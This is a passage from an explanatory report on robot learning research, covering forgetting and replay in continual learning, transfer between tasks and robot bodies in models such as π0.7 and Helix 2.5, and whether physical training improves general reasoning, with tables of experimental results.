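On the untrained Spatial tasks, sequential training raised the success rate from 51.5 to 57.1 percent, while joint training left it about the same. Sequential training also improved performance on untrained tasks in the other two suites, though joint training did slightly better on Object.

Little forgetting occurred even without methods designed to prevent it. One such method, elastic weight consolidation, reached only 66.1 percent on the Spatial tasks because it restricted new learning. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when Hu and colleagues changed the task order, varied the lighting or camera position between tasks, or used other models and simulators. Retention also remained high over a sequence of 30 tasks.

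Removing any one of the three ingredients ruined the result. These are the final figures for the Spatial suite:

| Training | Success on trained tasks (%) | Points lost | Success on untrained tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Small network instead of a large one | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| All weights instead of adapters | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

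The small network's success rate fell from 66.8 percent to 13.1 percent, although it seems to forget fairly little by this version of the forgetting measure. The measure counts only what a model loses after training on a task, and the network had lost most of its initial ability before it reached the later tasks.

Keeping the update small doesn't seem to be the only reason the adapters work. Hu and colleagues tried a much larger adapter, whose changes were on average about as complex as those from training all the weights, and it lost only 0.6 points. Full training had changed some layers far more than others, and the researchers suspect that this overwrote old knowledge. They didn't test that explanation by limiting the changes layer by layer.

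A large limitation of the recipe is that the robot was improving skills it already partly had. Hu and colleagues first gave each model some demonstrations, as few as 10 for the Spatial and Object suites, and chose training tasks at which it sometimes succeeded. Reinforcement learning that rewards only success can't improve a robot at a task it always fails. So these experiments are good evidence that a robot can refine several skills without losing them, but weaker evidence that it can learn entirely new ones.

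Training also took a lot of practice, with 10,240 attempts at each Spatial task. Assuming 30 seconds per physical attempt, one robot would need about 18 days of nonstop work to practice five such tasks, not counting the time to put the objects back. Sequential training could match joint training, but only after Hu and colleagues doubled the practice on the weakest task in each of the three settings with the largest gaps, so learning in sequence was slightly less efficient in these tests.

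### Ten tasks on real arms

Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments on a pair of physical robot arms. They collected 500 demonstrations for each single-arm task and 300 for each two-arm task. They gave partial credit for incomplete attempts. When the task was to hang a cup on a rack, for example, the robot earned a quarter of the score for grasping the cup and another quarter for bringing it close to the peg.

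The single-arm scores after training show where the forgetting happened:

| Training | Bowls | Cup | Button | Towel | Box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| All tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |
| In sequence, no replay | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| In sequence, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

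Pushing the box was the last task, so the model without replay could still do it after losing most of its other skills. On the two-arm tasks, the average without replay was 38.3.

Zhu and colleagues think joint training did worse than replay with the same number of training steps because the tasks interfere with one another when a model learns them all at once. But they used only one random seed, and the joint model might have learned to press the button with more training, so the result doesn't show that the best performance joint training can reach is lower than replay's.

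How often the robot replayed old examples mattered as much as how many it stored. When replay took up 5 percent of training steps, the robot lost 21.1 points on earlier tasks. At 20 percent it gained 1.5 points on them, and at 50 percent it gained 8.7 but learned new tasks less well.

Zhu and colleagues then alternated single-arm and two-arm tasks in one sequence of ten, and the usual amount of replay was no longer enough. When the robot learned a task for one arm, training pushed the other arm towards doing nothing, which damaged the two-arm skills. They raised replay to 30 percent of steps and drew two-arm examples twice as often as single-arm ones. With those changes, the robot lost only 2.7 points on average over the whole sequence, but the method required engineers who knew which skills were fragile.

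Zhu and colleagues make three criticisms of simulated tests:

- The tasks are too similar. The robot, its surroundings and its possible movements stay much the same, so new tasks interfere less with old ones than they would in a real building.
- Models may already have seen the test tasks in pretraining.
- Experimenters often scale the robot's movements using data from the whole sequence, including tasks it hasn't reached yet. A robot at work can't have that information.

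### Why the results differ

The studies agree much more closely when we compare models trained in the same way. Large models that learned by imitation without replay lost 56 to 76 points in Huihan Liu's simulated tests and 79 in Hu's. On Zhu's physical robot arms, they lost 81 points on single-arm tasks and 69 on two-arm tasks. With enough replay, average losses were close to zero in simulation and on the physical arms. The studies use slightly different measures, so small differences between their results mean little.

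Zhu and colleagues say that real data caused more forgetting than earlier simulated tests had reported. This is true if their results without replay are compared with Huihan Liu's headline results, which used replay, but simulated robots without replay forgot almost as much. Whether a robot learns by imitation or from its own practice explains far more of the apparent disagreement than whether the tests are simulated or real.

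Task variety matters when few frames are stored for replay. With 100 frames stored per task, Huihan Liu's team found that π0 lost 4 points on LIBERO-Object, where the robot always puts something in a basket, but 23 on the more varied LIBERO-10. GR00T lost 12 points on LIBERO-Object and 53 on LIBERO-10. A household robot's tasks are even more varied, so it would probably need more replay than results on the easier suites suggest.

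Overlap with pretraining data could make old skills easier to keep or recover, and the experiments with π0 and GR00T don't rule that out. But it can't fully explain low forgetting, because the copy of π0 that started from random weights forgot nothing with 1,000 frames per task. Any overlap also didn't prevent the pretrained models from forgetting when they trained without replay.

What a robot stores may matter too. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment*, kept just one complete demonstration per old task for π0.5. They trained only the part of the model that produces movements. After the last task, the average success rates in percent were:

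| Method | LIBERO-Long | First five LIBERO-Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Weight penalty | 15.4 | 21.0 |
| Replay alone | 66.6 | 53.6 |
| Info-VLA | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| Joint training | 92.4 | 98.4 |

Info-VLA is Zhao and colleagues' own method. They noticed that after a model learned a new task, its attention during an old task spread from the relevant objects, such as a cup, to the background. Info-VLA therefore keeps a frozen copy of the model as it was before each new task. When the current model sees a stored example, training encourages it to represent the example as the frozen copy does and to preserve the links between the image and the instruction. This helps, but Info-VLA still trails joint training by a large margin, about 19 points on one suite and 34 on the other.

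One stored demonstration per task worked better on the physical arms, where the loss was only about 9 points. This may be partly because Zhu's robot used a fifth of its steps for old examples, no matter how few it had. Partial credit also makes losses look smaller. Choosing stored frames at random tends to miss short but critical moments, such as closing the gripper, so *PHASER* (2026) gives each phase of a movement equal space and replays phases at high risk of being forgotten more often. With the same amount of storage, this raised average success in LIBERO by up to 31 percent over ordinary replay.

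### Scaling the robot's movements

Zhu's third criticism concerns action normalisation, a step that engineers usually treat as routine. Before training, they convert each movement to a standard scale:

scaled movement = 2 × (movement − low) / (high − low) − 1

"Low" and "high" are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in some dataset, so most scaled values fall between −1 and 1. When the robot acts, software converts the model's output back into a physical movement.

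Suppose a joint turns between −1 and 1 degree per step in the first task. A later task that needs a turn of 6 degrees then requires an output of 6, far outside the usual range of −1 to 1. If engineers change the range to −6 to 6 degrees for the later task, an output of 0.5 that used to mean half a degree now means 3 degrees, which can spoil the old skill even if the weights haven't changed. A very wide range magnifies small errors. With a range of −60 to 60 degrees, an output error of 0.05 turns the joint 3 degrees too far.

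*FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, tested this on the same type of arms. The researchers trained π0.5 with replay on the single-arm tasks and the two-arm tasks, each set in two orders. The table gives final average scores for four of the five schemes they compared.

| Data that sets the scale | Single-arm, first order | Single-arm, second order | Two-arm, first order | Two-arm, second order | Average |
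|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task only | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| Each task separately | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 | 62.0 |
| Current task and replay, updated each time | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 | 59.0 |
| General movements recorded beforehand | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 95.3 |

Zhu's headline score of 97.2 came from using the first task to set the scale, which requires no information from later tasks. This worked because the first task, stacking bowls, involves a fairly wide range of movement. When the button task came first, the same method scored 45.7. Backward transfer in that order was +0.1, so the low score came from failing to learn the later tasks well, not from forgetting earlier ones.

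FAN (foresight action normalization) sets a fixed action scale from eight recordings of general movements, such as reaching, grasping, pushing and rotating, which an operator makes before the robot learns any of the tasks. Making the range 2.5 times wider cut the average score by about 24 points in the two sequences where Hong and colleagues tried it. Someone still has to guess what kinds of movement the robot will need, but that is much easier than predicting its future tasks. The results are encouraging because a simple fix removed a problem that looked like a failure of learning. They also suggest caution about any continual learning result from only one task order.

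### Old tasks in new conditions

A robot can pass retention tests and still lose a useful skill. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (November 2026) repeated the replay experiment with π0 and again found almost no forgetting on the standard LIBERO tasks. They then tested the same tasks with changes the robot hadn't trained on, including different lighting, camera angles, object layouts and wording.

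| Suite | Points lost in the usual conditions | Points lost in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

The robot already performed worse in changed conditions just after learning a task, and its performance there often fell to almost zero after it learned one or two more. Replay may have caused part of this drop, since the stored frames all came from the usual conditions and could have taught the model to rely on them. Ruiz and colleagues found that the model still held information about where objects were, but in a form that the rest of the network could no longer use properly. If so, the skill might be recoverable, as in Huihan Liu's retraining experiment.

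This result is the most serious challenge to the optimistic findings, because a real kitchen never looks the same twice. However, it comes from one model, one replay method and one random seed. Hu's model improved on tasks it hadn't trained on, so learning from practice may preserve more flexibility than replaying demonstrations. Testing that would require running Hu's model under the changed conditions after each new task.

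### From ten tasks to a working life

Most of these sequences contain five or ten tasks, and the longest has 30. Replay becomes harder as the number of tasks grows. Zhu and colleagues kept a store of 100 demonstrations for the single-arm tasks and divided it equally among the old ones. When the robot learned its fifth task, it had 25 demonstrations of each old task and spent an average of 250 training steps replaying each. With 100 old tasks, the same rules would leave one demonstration and 10 steps for each. Engineers could enlarge the store and train for longer, but each new skill would then take more training than the last. Old tasks that resemble one another might need less replay, which would slow this increase.

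The experimenters also told the robots when each task began, and the replay method used that information to divide its stored data. In Hu's tests, the simulator reported whether each attempt had succeeded, which a deployed robot would have to judge for itself.

The evidence from physical robots is narrower than the evidence from simulation. Zhu's and Hong's experiments come from the same laboratory and use the same type of arm, and Hong and colleagues based each score on ten attempts. The robots also learned from hundreds of demonstrations of each task that people had collected, rather than from their own experience.

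## Experiments on transfer between tasks and between robot bodies

Even a robot that never forgets a skill learns slowly if each new skill takes hundreds of demonstrations. Training on many tasks and robot bodies would speed progress if it let a model learn the next task with fewer demonstrations, or none. Most of the evidence comes from companies that train one model on data from many sources and then test it on something new.

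### Pooling data from different robots

DeepMind's Gato (2022) was an early attempt to build one model for many kinds of tasks. It used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. This showed that one network can learn very different skills. It was much weaker evidence that the skills help one another, because DeepMind had trained Gato on examples of nearly everything it did.

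Open X-Embodiment (2023), a collaboration between robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. For laboratories with little data, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 percent more often, on average, than their own methods. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the model did no better than one trained on that laboratory's recordings alone. A much larger model did benefit from the pooled data, so the smaller one probably lacked the capacity to learn from such varied recordings.

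Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025 and also trained versions of the model with part of the data left out. It tested them on mobile robots and kept the roughly 400 hours of mobile-robot recordings in every version's training data.

| Training data | Success in familiar conditions (%) | Instructions followed in unfamiliar conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| No web data | 82 | 80 |
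| No recordings from the older π0 dataset of other robots | 67 | 67 |
| No recordings from stationary robots in other homes | 57 | 33 |

The recordings from other homes mattered most, even though they came from stationary robots. Web data hardly affected success in familiar conditions, but it helped the robot follow instructions in unfamiliar ones.

Leaving out a source also shrinks the dataset, so the loss of volume may have hurt the robot's performance more than the loss of variety. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* describes a relevant experiment by Fanqi Lin and colleagues with more than 40,000 demonstrations. Robots kept improving as the researchers added new places and objects, whereas extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually helped little.

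Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested whether more varied data helps when the amount of data is held constant. They trained one copy of π0.7, Physical Intelligence's model from April 2026, without the 20 percent of its robot data that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20 percent. On short tasks for which the company had collected no data, such as scooping rice into a cooker, the copy without the varied data did much worse than the other. This is good evidence that breadth itself helps, though the varied 20 percent may also have contained more recordings that resembled the test tasks.

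### How π0.7 learns from uneven data

π0.7 has about 5 billion weights. Some 4 billion belong to a version of Google's Gemma 3, a language model that can also interpret images. A smaller network of 860 million weights produces the movements, 50 short steps at a time. The model can use up to four cameras, with up to six past frames from each, taken a second apart.

Its training data includes skilled and clumsy demonstrations, attempts by earlier models, videos of people and material from the web. Engineers often discard poor robot recordings. If half the recordings of a folding task are quick and clean and half are slow with a dropped sleeve, a model that can't tell them apart learns something in between. But discarding the poor ones also makes the data less varied.

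Ai and colleagues kept the poor recordings and labelled them. Besides the overall task, such as cleaning the kitchen, the model may receive:

- the current step, such as opening the fridge door
- pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards
- the length of the recording, as a measure of speed
- a quality score from 1 to 5
- a note of whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the recording

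The team hid some of these labels at random during training so that the model could also work without them. Operators running the robot ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a pace that only about 15 percent of the recordings beat. A separate image generator can draw the goal pictures, updating them at least every four seconds.

To test the labels, Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed. They then trained models on the top 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent, with and without labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Models trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, although the added recordings were worse on average. Without labels, extra data could make the model worse, so pooling data doesn't always help.

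### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence recorded most of its laundry-folding data on small, light robots with two arms. It then tried the π0.7 model on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The training data included this pair doing other tasks, but never folding laundry.

π0.7 folded T-shirts successfully in 80 percent of attempts. Ten human operators, steering the same arms by remote control, succeeded in 80.6 percent. They had an average of 375 hours of experience with various robots, but they had never folded a shirt with these arms either. With partial credit for unfinished folds, the operators were somewhat further ahead, at 90.9 percent to the model's 85.6.

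The model also changed its technique. People operating the small robots often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. Goal pictures improved its folding, probably because the image generator could show a good grasp on the new robot.

Transfer became harder as the bodies became less alike. Even the older models could set a table on a robot with no data for that task when several other kinds of robot had supplied data for it. When all the data came from the large UR5e pair and the test used small arms, π0.5 did badly at packing a bag into a backpack, while its successors π0.6 and π0.7 did well. The bodies differed most between small two-armed robots and a single UR5e arm that had to put a shirt into a bag. The two-armed robots use one arm to hold the bag open while the other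 puts the shirt in, so a single arm needs a different method. π0.7 used one and clearly beat both older models.

π0.7 succeeded 60 to 80 percent of the time on unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90 percent on many familiar tasks. That is a strong result given that the model had no demonstrations of the task on that robot. A factory or household would still need to provide more training or supervision to match the success rate on familiar tasks.

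### One model in place of several specialists

Physical Intelligence had earlier trained separate models to fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes, using reinforcement learning on the robots' own attempts. π0.7 matched those models' success rates with one set of weights, and it built more boxes and folded more mixed laundry per hour.

But π0.7 had trained on recordings from the specialists' practice. A version trained without any recordings of earlier models' attempts did worse on all these tasks. So breadth did not make the skills easier to acquire in the first place, because the specialists still had to practise. The company did gain a way to merge the specialists' skills into one model without losing performance. This resembles, on a very small scale, Beren Millidge's suggestion of a central model that trains on what specialised agents have learned.

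### The air fryer

*π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's summary of its own work, presents loading an air fryer as an example of combining old skills to do something new. When an operator told the robot to load a sweet potato into the fryer, it made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato.

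The company then used several of these coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. Afterwards, the robot could load the fryer by itself about as well as with live coaching. Teaching the new skill took some conversation and a little training, and nobody had to demonstrate the task by steering the robot's arms. The person mostly supplied the plan, and the model could already produce the movements it needed.

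It is less clear how new the task was. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two training recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some footage from DROID, a public collection of robot data. It said these looked quite different from its test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* objects that in the DROID clip, an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task as putting in a sweet potato.

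The company had already answered this kind of objection in Ai and colleagues' paper. They concede that with so much data, nobody can be certain which tasks are new, and that the model may mostly be "remixing" behaviour from other situations. In their view, this remixing is what combining skills means, and the practical benefit is the same either way.

They are right that the new skill takes much less work to teach if one clip from a different robot can replace hundreds of demonstrations. The Decoder's objection matters more for predicting what the robot can do next. A model that needs a close precedent will improve quickly at common chores, which someone has probably recorded, and slowly at unusual ones. The air-fryer test can't show how π0.7 would perform without any precedent.

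### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, tested a different kind of breadth. In September 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put robots to work in them "without any new training". Figure's write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, compares two versions of the model that controlled the robots, one that started from random weights and one that had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of videos of human behaviour. Both versions then received the same training on three chores.

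Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of the test, reproduces the counts:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

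Figure's text gives the lower total as 9 percent, although 35 of 420 is 8.3.

Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Such scoring magnifies differences on long tasks. If a robot has the same independent chance of success with each of 14 toys, that chance must be about 94 percent for the robot to clear them all in 40 percent of trials, and about 81 percent to do so in 5 percent. On that assumption, Index cut the failures per toy by about two-thirds, while the rate of finished jobs rose eightfold.

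"Zero-shot" usually means that a system attempts something it wasn't specifically trained to do. Here the term applied to the homes, the furniture, and the toys, towels and bedding. Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes, and it checked that the test objects didn't appear in the data used to teach the chores. It also kept the weights fixed from one home to the next.

Figure had already fine-tuned the model on each chore with data from other places. It used a separate set of final weights for each chore, such as making beds or folding towels, whereas π0.7 does all its tasks with one set.

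Index may well contain the same chores too. The news site Infobae reports that Figure said no test task makes up more than 1.9 percent of the pretraining data, but even that small share can be a lot of video. Figure's *Introducing Index* says contributors had already uploaded more than 16 million videos through a phone app, and 1.9 percent of 16 million is about 300,000.

The comparison isolates the effect of Index well, because Figure kept the design, the chore training and the test conditions the same. But the baseline is weak because it started from random weights, while most robot models, including Figure's previous model, Helix 02, start from a network already trained on text and images. The comparison therefore shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than pretraining on text and images.

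Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a version of Helix 02 that had trained in the place where it was tested. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5, tested in unfamiliar homes, matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task data. This is closer to direct evidence that broad training reduces the data needed to learn a skill, although the two models differed in more than their use of Index.

### Learning from videos of people

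Training a robot model on video of people is a form of transfer between bodies, and whether it works may depend on how broadly the model has already trained on robot data. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that the benefit emerges as a model's robot training becomes larger and more varied. The researchers compared the patterns inside the network when it processed recordings of people and of robots. Without robot pretraining, the patterns for people and robots were completely separate. With more varied pretraining, they increasingly overlapped, and models with more overlap did better on unfamiliar tasks.

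One plausible explanation is that a model that has controlled only one gripper represents a human hand as unrelated to it, while a model that has controlled many learns what they have in common. The overlap is only a correlation, so it doesn't prove this. But if this explanation is right, each additional robot body contributes more than its own recordings, because it also makes a vast supply of human video more useful.

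Helix 2.5's broad training used only Index, which suggests that robot pretraining isn't always necessary. Figure may have made up for the missing robot data with a huge amount of human video, or its humanoid's resemblance to a person may have helped. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

Researchers have also measured how quickly the benefit grows. When NVIDIA pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person human video, prediction error on human video fell by about the same amount each time the hours doubled. Figure found a similarly regular decline over an eightfold range of Index data, and used its smaller training runs to predict the error of the largest almost exactly.

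Regular improvement makes investment easier to plan, but the returns diminish. On NVIDIA's curve, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours of video brings roughly the same gain as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much additional video. Prediction error is also only a proxy for success. A slightly better prediction of where a hand will move next may make no difference to most chores, or it may be enough to stop a robot from dropping a towel.

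### New bodies at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has moved skills between robots since at least Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, when tasks learned on the two-armed robot ALOHA 2 also worked on the humanoid Apollo, according to SMARTmania's *Gemini AI najdete i v humanoidních robotech*. But in July 2026, Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that moving skills from one body to another "remains incredibly difficult".

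Some of DeepMind's own figures suggest that adapting a model to a new robot body is getting easier. According to gmagazine, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a version for robots that can't rely on a network connection, adapts to new two-armed robots in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. In a test of how performance grew with more data from a robot called the SO101, its success rate rose from 6.7 to 53.3 percent, while the previous version's rose from 0 to 6.7 percent. Google changed more than the breadth of the training data between versions, so breadth can't explain the whole improvement, but answering the question requires measurements of this kind.

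Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. It succeeded 30 to 100 percent more often than its predecessor, depending on the task, and worked 20 to 30 percent faster. A 100 percent increase in the success rate could mean a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 45 to 90 percent. The model runs on Apollo 2, which has five-fingered hands, and on the Franka Duo, which has two-fingered grippers. Its training included 5,000 hours of touch data in a form that different robots can share.

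At two Mercedes-Benz factories, Apollo 2 robots sorted loose parts into trays with 96 percent success after a few weeks of extra training, so broad pretraining didn't remove the need to specialise. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, Parada told Ars Technica that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. π0.7's success against its specialists suggests that the trade-off isn't absolute, but a factory has little use for a robot's wider abilities if they make it less accurate at the factory's own tasks.

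Cheaper new skills also have to repay the cost of the broad training:

Skills needed to break even = cost of the broad data / saving per skill

Suppose a company spends 100,000 hours collecting varied data, which reduces the work of teaching each new skill from 200 hours to 50. This saves time overall only after about 670 skills (100,000 / 150). The data would be a waste for a factory robot with ten jobs, but worthwhile for a model that thousands of customers use on many kinds of robot, and the company could use it again for its next model. These figures are invented, but they show why collecting varied data can look inefficient in a small experiment and still speed up the field.

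### Training on everything, then freezing the weights

Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google each trained a model on pooled data and fixed its weights before the tests. The results therefore support training on broad data, but not continual learning. They also cover only physical tasks, so they don't show whether the same training improves language or reasoning.

In the shirt-folding test, the human operators were making their first attempts with the heavy arms, and they would presumably have improved within days. π0.7's weights don't change as it folds shirts, and it can use only the last few seconds of camera footage. Its coaching for the air fryer comes closer to learning on the job, but engineers had to gather the coaching sessions and train the model on them afterwards. The progress from π0.5 to π0.7 came from the same kind of periodic retraining, some of it on recordings of earlier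 models at work.

Pooled training also avoids forgetting, because old tasks stay in the training data throughout. A robot that learned the same tasks one after another might not develop the same overlap between bodies, even if replay preserved its old skills.

Zhu and colleagues found that learning tasks in sequence with replay could beat joint training, but they used only ten tasks and didn't test the models on an unfamiliar robot. A larger version of their experiment would train two copies of a model like π0.7 on the same recordings, one in shuffled order and one in the order the robots collected them. Engineers could then count how many demonstrations each copy needed to learn a new task on a new body.

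## Experiments on whether physical training improves general abilities

AGI in the cognitive sense must be able to write code, prove theorems and plan a budget, so physical training would speed progress towards it only if training on robot data also made models better at such tasks. Most robot research relies on transfer in the opposite direction, from text and images to robots.

### From text and images to robots

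Zitkovich, Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *RT-2* (2023) that knowledge from the web can transfer to robot control. They took models already trained on web images and text and taught them to write robot movements as strings of numbers, much as the models write text. RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time in situations missing from the robot data, compared with 32 percent for its predecessor RT-1, which had learned mainly from robot recordings.

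General-purpose language models can now control robots too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Because the body was simulated, the test doesn't show how well the model would control real hardware.

Knowledge about the physical world can also shorten a robot's training. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-R1.5*, started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general image-and-text model with 8 billion weights. They taught it to answer questions about what a robot sees, plan the robot's actions and point to where the robot should act. They then trained both the original and the new model to control the simulated arm in LIBERO. After 10,000 training steps, the new model succeeded 92 percent of the time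 and the original 82 percent. After 80,000 steps, the rates were 97 and 96 percent.

But this kind of transfer can be narrow. *VLASER* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared starting points for robot training, all based on InternVL3, a general model with 2 billion weights. The table gives average success rates in percent on three simulated robots.

| Extra training before robot control | WidowX arm | Google robot | Two-armed robot |
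|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Questions about physical scenes from public datasets | 43.2 | 68.7 | 54.5 |
| Questions about images from the test robots themselves | 65.1 | 76.2 | 67.5 |

Training on the public datasets greatly improved the model's answers about physical scenes but hardly helped it control a robot. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ordinary pictures and a robot's view of its workspace. With so little transfer between two related tasks, we can't assume that learning to control a robot would improve a model's algebra.

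### Keeping an ability and improving it

Many robotics papers report that a model "retains" its general abilities after physical training. This means the training did little harm, but not that it helped. Suppose a model scores 60 on a mathematics test both before and after physical training, while a copy trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary data reaches 64. The physically trained model has kept its ability but scores 4 points lower than the copy.

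Researchers usually report only the change from before to after, but the claim about speed depends on the comparison with the other copy.

Early attempts to train language models on robot data struggled even to preserve the models' existing abilities. Driess, Xia and colleagues at Google built *PaLM-E* (2023) by further training existing language models on images and robot data. On tests that required writing text, the smallest version, with 12 billion weights, performed 87.3 percent worse than the language model it was built from. The largest, with 562 billion, performed only 3.9 percent worse. The smaller loss was encouraging for using one model for both robots and conversation, but even in the largest version, the added training did not improve language performance.

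Embodied-R1.5 shows how far retention has improved in small models. Yuan and colleagues tested it and the original Qwen3-VL-8B on seven standard vision tests:

| Test | What it asks about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 85.7 | 83.3 |
| SEED | General image understanding | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| MMMU | University subjects, with images | 52.0 | 54.8 |
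| RealWorldQA | Photographs of everyday scenes | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 92.3 | 93.1 |

The average score barely changed, from 78.6 to 78.3. The gains on MMMU and ScienceQA, the two tests closest to academic reasoning, could support the case for embodiment, but they may have had other causes. The researchers mixed in a lot of general data, including logic and general image questions, to prevent forgetting, and the later reinforcement learning also rewarded correct mathematical answers. Any of this could have produced the two gains, and the researchers did not train a copy of the model on the general data alone for comparison. The score on photographs of everyday scenes also fell by 1.9 points, which would be odd if physical training had caused the gains.

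### Questions about scenes and recordings of movement

"Physical training" can mean training on two very different kinds of data. The first is pictures with written questions and answers about, for example, which cup is nearest or where there is room for a plate. The second is recordings of robots, from which the model learns to predict the next movement. The recordings matter more to the argument that a body is essential, because a model can learn from pictures and questions without any connection to a robot.

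Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025) reports scores after each kind of training. The company started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model from the same family as Yuan's, and first trained it on images and text, emphasizing space and planning. It then trained the result, Lumo-1, on movements from several types of two-armed robot, with image and text data making up only about 6 percent of the total.

| Spatial test | Original model | After images and text | After robot movements |
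|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 79.1 | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| EmbSpatial | 71.3 | 75.6 | 71.7 |
| Where2Place | 10.9 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| RoboSpatial | 46.5 | 62.6 | 56.6 |
| BLINK | 81.7 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| RefSpatial | 7.0 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| SAT | 62.7 | 74.7 | 69.3 |

Training on images and text produced all the improvement. Training on robot movements then lowered every score, although most stayed above the original model's. The tests measured spatial reasoning, which learning to move a robot ought to help most.

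Lumo-1 got better at moving. In unfamiliar rooms, its accuracy in carrying out instructions it had understood rose from about 87 to 93 percent. But it got worse at instructions that required general knowledge or abstract concepts, such as moving "the animal that eats bamboo" to a box. The company attributes this decline to the small share of image and text data in the training data. A third round of training, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before moving, reversed much of the decline.

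A second experiment separates the two kinds of data more cleanly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training*, wrote more than 6,000 questions about robots at work, covering space, planning, mistakes and what a person nearby wants. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on different mixtures:

| Training | Score on the questions (%) |
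|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 58.6 |
| Image questions, general and physical | 82.7 |
| Robot movements only | 0.0 |
| Both | 80.4 |

The model may have scored zero because it stopped producing written answers after training that rewarded only movement codes. It could probably still recognise a bowl. The comparison between the second and fourth rows is more informative. Adding robot movements to the training on image questions lowered the score on questions about robots by 2.3 points. The drop is small, and the mixed training may have left less practice on the questions themselves, but the comparison gives no sign that learning to move improved the model's reasoning.

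Training on movement data improved robot control. After a further round of robot training, the copies that had already learned movements found and picked up objects more often than the copy that had seen only questions. Using both kinds of data throughout gave the best results. The experiment therefore gives robot companies good reason to train on both, but it gives no such reason to companies that only want a model that reasons better.

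### Why some gains on spatial tests look so large

Vlaser's average score over 12 tests of physical reasoning and planning rose from 15.2 to 45.3 for the version with 2 billion weights and from 22.3 to 51.3 for the version with 8 billion. The changes varied a lot between tests. On Where2Place, in which a model must point to a suitable empty space, the larger version's score rose from 10.0 to 69.5. On MMSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning across several images, the larger version's score rose only from 25.7 to 27.2, and the smaller version's fell from 25.3 to 23.6.

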